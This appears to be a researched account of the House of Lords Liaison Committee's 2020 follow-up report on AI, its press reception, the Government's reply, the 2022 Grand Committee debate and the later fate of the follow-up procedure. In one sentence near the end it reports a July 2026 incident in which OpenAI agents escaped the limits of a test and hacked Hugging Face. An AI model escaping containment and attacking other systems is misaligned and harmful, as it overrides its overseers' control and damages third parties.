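In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript, Wooldridge says that AI will become embedded in everything people do and will "not necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant", then adds "but it will make people redundant". UK Parliament's press notice, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), repeats the first part almost word for word as one of the report's findings, without naming him. It omits the second part and continues instead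 with a sentence from paragraph 46 about the need for different jobs after the pandemic.

Neither half of Wooldridge's sentence is in the numbered conclusions on jobs. The notice leaves out the committee's statement that there was no clear sense of the impact and instead gives the more reassuring half of one witness's forecast. The change may have been accidental, since the joined sentence reads smoothly and a press officer summarising a long document has to cut something. It still matters, because many people who read about a committee's report see only the notice.

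The word "complacency" also changed its meaning between the hearings and the title. Wooldridge had used it for people's readiness to trust an AI system without checking it. The committee used it in paragraph 72 about the Government, which had set up good advisory bodies but needed to coordinate them, and in paragraph 45 about a failure to prepare workers. The title may not have come from Wooldridge, and Hall's warning that the country must "keep up the impetus" is closer to what the committee meant. Wooldridge had said twice that people should not let a brittle system replace their own judgment, but the 17 conclusions do not include this point.

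The committee took up Wooldridge's remark that the UK's reputation for openness had suffered, writing that it would be a cause for great concern if the country was, "or is seen to be", less welcoming to leading researchers. The committee did not say whether the UK had become less competitive, a question on which the first panel had split two to one.

### Recommendations that did not come from the hearings

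The 2020 report has a separate heading for autonomous weapons, although nobody had asked the ministers about them. The recommendation dates from 2018, when the AI Committee asked for a UK definition the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world, and warned that without agreement the country could stumble through a "semantic haze", as Army Technology reported. Article 36, a group that campaigns for human control of weapons, wrote in *Lords AI committee* that the committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to settle the new wording. The Government had since refused twice to change its definition.

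The announcement of the Autonomy Development Centre on 19 November gave the drafters a reason to return to the subject. In paragraph 83 they predicted that the failure to align the definition would inhibit the centre's work, and asked the centre to make alignment its first priority. The prediction is plausible, because a country that defines a weapon differently from its allies may find it harder to agree rules with them. But the committee had heard no defence witness who could say whether the definition affected research. The request may also have been misdirected, since the definition belonged to the Ministry of Defence and a new research centre was unlikely to have the authority to change it.

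The source of the call for a Chief Data Officer is less certain. Neither minister mentioned such a post, nor did Gratton. Solloway came closest when she said that the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service, which ran the Government's digital work, were responsible for how departments used data. The committee may have taken the idea from earlier government plans. It wanted the new officer to promote AI in the public service and to make sure that civil servants understood it and used public data safely. These duties would have covered two subjects on which the ministers had given weak answers, training for civil servants and compliance with the data ethics framework. The demand for "immediate steps" suggests that the committee thought the appointment overdue.

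The press notice contains another finding with no obvious origin in the hearings: basic digital skills remained a problem, and around 10% of UK adults did not use the internet in 2018. This is not among the conclusions that the Government reprinted, so it probably comes from the discussion paragraphs. The figure predates the pandemic, which had moved much of daily life online.

### Publication and first reception

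Parliament published the report at one minute past midnight on Friday 18 December. The press notice opens with the coordination of policy and the need to put ethical principles into practice. It quotes only Clement-Jones, as the former chair of the AI Committee, and his statement closely follows paragraphs 71 to 73. McFall, whose committee had published the report, does not appear. Clement-Jones was the obvious choice because he knew the subject and had led the questioning and the drafting. When he opened the debate on the report in May 2022, he called it the Liaison Committee's report and a follow-up to "our" report of 2018 (Hansard, 2022).

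News coverage began almost at once. LBC's *Lords report warns against complacency around AI technology* (2020) appeared at four minutes past midnight, so the broadcaster must have had material in advance. The article led with coordination, the Chief Data Officer and the need to explain to people how AI uses their data, all prominent in the notice. Computer Weekly's *Government can’t be complacent with AI, says Lords report* also began with coordination, along with ethics.

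Some specialist readers emphasised other points. The law firm CMS took the main message to be that the UK, unlike the European Union, would have no separate AI regulation for the time being. The press notice had not mentioned the committee's view on cross-cutting regulation, though this was probably the report's most useful conclusion for companies that had to plan for new legal duties. The trade association techUK highlighted the supporting role for the CDEI and the Office for AI, and the proposals on retraining.

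Several readers attributed the report to the wrong committee. Allen & Overy's *UK House of Lords AI Report* correctly distinguished the Liaison Committee from the AI Committee, but Baker McKenzie's *House of Lords committee publishes new report* credited a "Liaison Committee on AI", which has never existed. In March 2021, Technology's Legal Edge's *No room for complacency* attributed the report to the AI Committee under Clement-Jones, as if it were still sitting. The mistake was understandable, because he had spoken for the report in public and his former colleagues had drafted it. Ministers made the same mistake when they addressed their formal reply to Clement-Jones and thanked the AI Committee for its recent report, more than two and a half years after that committee had ceased to exist.

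## The Government's response, the 2022 debate and later follow-up inquiries

### The ministers' reply

The Government's reply, which ministers had addressed to the wrong committee, appeared on Parliament's website on Monday 22 February 2021, according to the catalogue entry for the UK Government's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021). Governments have undertaken to answer most committee reports within two months (House of Lords, *Reports, special reports and government responses*), so the reply was due on 18 February and came four days late. That was prompt by the standards of the House. Lang had once waited about two years for a reply, and Smith (2026), the Leader of the House, counted 29 Lords reports since September 2024 that the Government had not answered in time, in a written answer titled *House of Lords*.

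Parts of the reply look hastily assembled. Ministers wrote that a fast-track visa scheme "will open on 20 February", although the reply came out two days after that date, and that they were expanding free online courses "today". Officials had probably copied both passages from older announcements. Somebody involved did know which committee had reported, because the document refers once to "the present liaison committee's recommendations".

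DCMS did not label its answers as acceptances or refusals. Sorted by what they committed the Government to do, the main ones look like this:

| Request | Government's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration rules that help research | A fast-track visa for scientists, with no limit on numbers | Accepted, as existing policy |
| Faster work on data trusts | More legal work by the AI Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute | Accepted |
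| A Chief Data Officer | Three senior digital appointments, none with that title | Accepted in part |
| A Cabinet Committee and a five-year strategy | Under consideration, with the AI Council's proposals | Deferred |
| National ethical standards from the CDEI | The CDEI's future role was under review | Deferred |
| An ICO training course by July 2021 | A working group would consider what regulators needed | Deferred |
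| A list of the industries most at risk | Details of general training programmes | Not answered |
| An aligned definition of autonomous weapons | No agreed international definition existed | Declined in effect |

Ministers did not reject any recommendation outright, and most of what they accepted was already under way. In response to the recommendation on a Chief Data Officer, they named the new leaders of the Government's digital work but did not say whether any of them would promote AI or train civil servants in it. They listed the CDEI's planned functions as monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but did not include setting standards.

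The committee had found no clear sense of how AI would affect jobs, and ministers responded with forecasts. The Office for National Statistics had estimated that about 7.5% of jobs were at high risk of automation, and the World Economic Forum had predicted that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 but create 133 million. Neither estimate accounted for the pandemic, and most of the World Economic Forum's forecast period had already passed.

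The Government's answer on autonomous weapons showed that the UK had accepted NATO's definitions of automated and autonomous systems after years of defending its own. But these definitions cover systems in general, and the Ministry of Defence had no working definition for autonomous weapons. Ministers supplied a table to show that allies disagreed. The United States counted any weapon that could select and engage targets without further human intervention, while France counted only those with no human supervision. The table supports the claim that there was no common standard to match, but it does not support the ministry's decision to do without a definition.

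### The Cabinet Committee and the training course

On coordination, ministers defended the existing division of responsibilities, much as Dinenage had at the hearing. The AI Council had just published its road map, which recommended a national strategy. The Government was considering the recommendation and said such a strategy would look at governance, including "Cabinet committee levels".

The Government reversed the order the Lords had proposed. It would decide on a strategy first and let those writing it consider whether a Cabinet Committee was needed. It published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, with objectives for ten years instead of five, but by May 2022 it had still not agreed to the committee. The Lords cannot take sole credit for the strategy, because the Government's advisers had also asked for one.

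The Government responded similarly to the request for a training course. Ministers passed it to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations. A sub-group under the ICO, which included the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute, would identify gaps in regulation, consider training needs and make recommendations. In one respect this improved on the committee's plan, which had left each regulator to find the gaps in its own field. But the Government said only that the work "may result" in a course, and it did not mention July 2021. It also expected regulators to report their own take-up to the working group, whereas the committee had wanted the Office for AI to monitor it.

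The Government never accepted the deadline for the course, and it is uncertain whether the ICO met it. No speaker mentioned the course in the debate of May 2022, ten months after it was due. Clement-Jones did not mention it even when he praised the regulators for building up expertise in auditing algorithms, which is weak evidence that no course existed.

### The debate of 25 May 2022

According to the notice of October 2020, the report would be debated in the chamber. The debate instead took place in Grand Committee, which meets in a side room and does not vote, 17 months after publication. Ten members spoke over an hour and three-quarters, while the House considered the Procurement Bill in the chamber. Four of the ten had belonged to the AI Committee. None of the six Liaison Committee members who had attended the hearings without speaking took part. The delay did allow peers to compare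 the Government's answers with the 15 months of events that followed.

Clement-Jones reviewed progress under five headings (Hansard, 2022). Under trust and understanding, he found too little recent progress on data trusts, especially on their legal structure, and called the Government's plans to loosen data protection law a backward step. Under jobs and skills, he was not convinced that the pace, scale and ambition of government action matched the challenge. Under the UK as a world leader, he discussed research visas and funding. The Government had stated in its reply that the UK would join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, but the UK and the EU had failed to agree, and British researchers lacked access to its funds.

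Clement-Jones was more positive about coordination and strategy, and thought the objectives of the new national strategy were "absolutely spot on". But he saw no mechanism to make central and local government follow the guidance on AI, and little sign of a public register of the algorithms in use. He said the Home Office still appeared to be "a law unto itself". Since the hearings, the Government had added to its guidance on AI with a framework for automated decisions and a transparency standard for public bodies. It also had guidelines on buying AI, but he found nothing relevant to them in the Procurement Bill.

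His position on ethics and regulation had changed since the 2020 report, which had opposed cross-cutting regulation for the time being. He now wanted "some horizontality", meaning common requirements across government, business and society, and he pointed out that the European Union's planned AI Act would oblige British firms to conform to some extent anyway. Lord Evans of Weardale, whose Committee on Standards in Public Life had reported on AI in 2020, still preferred to leave most of the work to each sector's regulator. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replying for the Government, said it was considering a set of cross-cutting principles and would publish a White Paper later that year. He did not say whether the principles would have legal force.

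The sharpest criticism concerned autonomous weapons, which Clement-Jones raised after his five headings. Lord Browne of Ladyton spent most of his speech on them. He thought the Government's answer on definitions alone justified the word "complacency" in the report's title, and he wanted international rules. The Bishop of Oxford called for a United Nations treaty. Parkinson promised a defence AI strategy that summer, with an updated statement of the UK's position on such weapons.

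Other peers raised narrower points. The Bishop thought the Government was weakest at educating the public about AI. St John asked what ministers were doing for small AI companies, for which the AI Committee had proposed a growth fund in 2018. Lord Bilimoria, then president of the CBI, a business group, asked why the culture department was responsible for digital policy. Baroness Merron, for the Opposition, asked how well the strategy had brought departments together.

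Parkinson gave the most detail on what the Government had funded, citing pilot data trusts, 2,000 further scholarships for courses in AI and data science, and 1,000 more PhD places. He promised an update on how the strategy was working in a forthcoming action plan. He did not answer St John's question about small companies or Bilimoria's about departments, and he mentioned neither the Cabinet Committee nor the Chief Data Officer. Clement-Jones called the reply elegant but added that members always wanted "stronger meat".

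Members agreed to the motion, which was only to take note of the report. Parliament's record of the follow-up inquiry ends on the same day. No committee was then specifically responsible for checking whether the Government did what it had told the House it would do.

### Responsibility for AI by 2026

Other Lords committees later took up some of the inquiry's subjects. Browne had reminded the House that the AI Committee thought autonomous weapons deserved a separate inquiry. Later in 2022 the Liaison Committee heard a proposal for one, and the resulting committee on AI in weapon systems finished its work in 2023–24. The Government accepted most of the committee's recommendations, according to the House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* (2024). In February 2024 the permanent Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the technology behind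 modern chatbots.

The House has not appointed another special inquiry committee on AI as a whole. Lord Rook proposed one on AI and society in November 2025, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee shortlisted it with six other subjects. Members chose childhood vaccination, national resilience, numeracy and the Domestic Abuse Act instead. Peers had sent in 41 suggestions, the chair told the House when it approved the four subjects (Hansard (2025)).

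The arrangement that Dinenage had defended in 2020 did not last. On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan to congratulate him on his new role as "Minister for AI attending Cabinet". Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), went to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. One named minister therefore held the AI post and attended Cabinet, where the AI Committee had wanted clear responsibility in 2018. He still worked across two departments, and a minister attending Cabinet is not the Cabinet Committee that the 2020 report recommended.

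There is no evidence that the Lords brought this about. By then there had been a general election, the departments that shared AI policy in 2020 had been reorganised, and AI had become a far more urgent subject for ministers. Onwurah's letter did not mention the Lords' reports. Half of it questioned how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, while taking a senior role at the AI company Anthropic. The other half concerned an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Events like these explain the appointment at least as well as the Lords' recommendation from six years earlier, which had not asked for a single minister.

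### Seven follow-up reports

The Liaison Committee kept using the new procedure for almost three years. A March 2025 copy of the Committee's *Reports, special reports and government responses* lists seven follow-up reports, including the one on AI. The last column below shows the number of days from the publication of each report to that of the Government's response.

| Former committee | Follow-up report | Government response | Days |
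|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 18 December 2020 | 22 February 2021 | 66 |
| Political polling | 21 December 2020 | None listed | – |
| Financial exclusion | 24 April 2021 | 15 June 2021 | 52 |
| Equality Act 2010 and disability | 9 September 2021 | 29 November 2021 | 81 |
| Citizenship and civic engagement | 29 March 2022 | 9 June 2022 | 72 |
| Licensing Act 2003 | 11 July 2022 | 8 November 2022 | 120 |
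| Seaside towns | 21 July 2023 | 3 November 2023 | 105 |

Only the response on financial exclusion came within two months. The polling report may not have needed a response, because that inquiry was largely about an industry that regulates itself. When McFall began to follow up the report in early 2020, he wrote to the British Polling Council rather than to a minister.

Baroness Tyler had once lobbied alone for 18 months on financial exclusion. This time a minister wrote to her as the committee's former chair, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator concerned, published its own response eight days after the Government's. In the AI follow-up, members had put requests to the ICO, the CDEI and the AI Council, but the list includes no separate reply from any of them.

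The House of Lords Liaison Committee seems to have kept the short format. Its notice, *Committee activity in House of Lords reviewed during 2021-22 Parliamentary Session*, describes follow-up sessions on three subjects, with a report "after each evidence session". This suggests one sitting per inquiry, although the notice is careless, misdating the Licensing Act and omitting the citizenship inquiry. The dates of other papers fit the same pattern. For financial exclusion, members declared their interests on 15 March 2021, the committee met the next day, and the report appeared less than six weeks later. The Licensing Act and seaside reports each took about four months from the equivalent point.

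It is less clear whether former members continued to write the reports, because the published lists of documents do not show who drafted them. Former members certainly kept a formal role. In March 2022, two weeks before the follow-up report came out, Lord Hodgson of Astley Abbotts, who had chaired the citizenship committee, signed a letter to a minister jointly with the Senior Deputy Speaker. Staff sometimes returned as well. Clement-Jones thanked two members of the AI Committee's original team for their help in 2020.

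### From hearings to letters

After its seaside towns report of July 2023, the Liaison Committee relied on letters for its follow-up work. It had always used them, and some had led to hearings. McFall's letter about citizenship went out with the one about AI in February 2020, and hearings on citizenship followed two years later. Other letters, such as one in 2021 about the rural economy, led to no follow-up report. In 2023–24 the committee wrote to ministers about the work of at least six former committees, on subjects from bribery to youth unemployment, but the seaside towns report was the only follow-up report it completed. For the next year, the House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* (2025) mentions only letters.

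UK Parliament published four of these letters on 16 January 2024, and ministers' replies appeared between two and just over three months later, compared with almost seven months for Solloway's reply on AI. Replies were slower the next year. In *Letter from Lord Gardiner of Kimble, Chair of the Liaison Committee*, Gardiner (2025) asked the Home Office in May about the former committee on digital fraud. Parliament published the answer, Hanson's (2025) *Letter from Lord Hanson of Flint, Minister of State*, in November. On the same day, it published Creagh's (2025) *Letter from Mary Creagh CBE MP*, a reply to a similar enquiry about land use.

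The change may have happened simply because letters take the committee little work. Former chairs may also have stopped asking for hearings, since the rule requires them to make the request and the published lists contain none. Either way, ministers who reply by letter do not face unplanned questions.

In 2024 the House also used a more expensive method to follow up an old inquiry. It appointed a full special inquiry committee to review the report of Lord Shutt's committee on public inquiries, ten years after that committee was set up. Lord Norton of Louth introduced the new committee's report in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Public Inquiries* (2025). His committee asked the Liaison Committee to monitor what happened to its recommendations, and to look into a new committee that would do the same for public inquiries generally. A speaker in the debate said that select committees had reviewed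 the implementation of only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. By November 2025 the Liaison Committee had decided to wait and see what the Commons did about a public inquiries committee.

Independent assessments of the follow-up procedure are hard to find. The Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, recalled in *Contributing to the first full scale review of Lords scrutiny committees* that it had told the original review the Lords needed stronger follow-up, but that was before the procedure existed. The Liaison Committee's published summaries list the inquiries it has followed up but contain no assessment of whether they changed anything. Browne thought it proper that the AI report was the first to be followed up in this way, because of its reputation, and Clement-Jones thanked the Liaison Committee for the procedure. Neither compared the procedure with a letter or with the older practice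 of leaving follow-up to the former chair.

It is unclear whether the procedure is still in use in 2026. There is no sign that the House has withdrawn it, and follow-up by letter continued through 2025, but the last known report based on hearings is the one on seaside towns. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede has chaired the committee since May 2026. In August, the latest publications listed on its web page were a set of minutes, a letter about international agreements, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of House of Lords committee activity in 2025/26* (2026).
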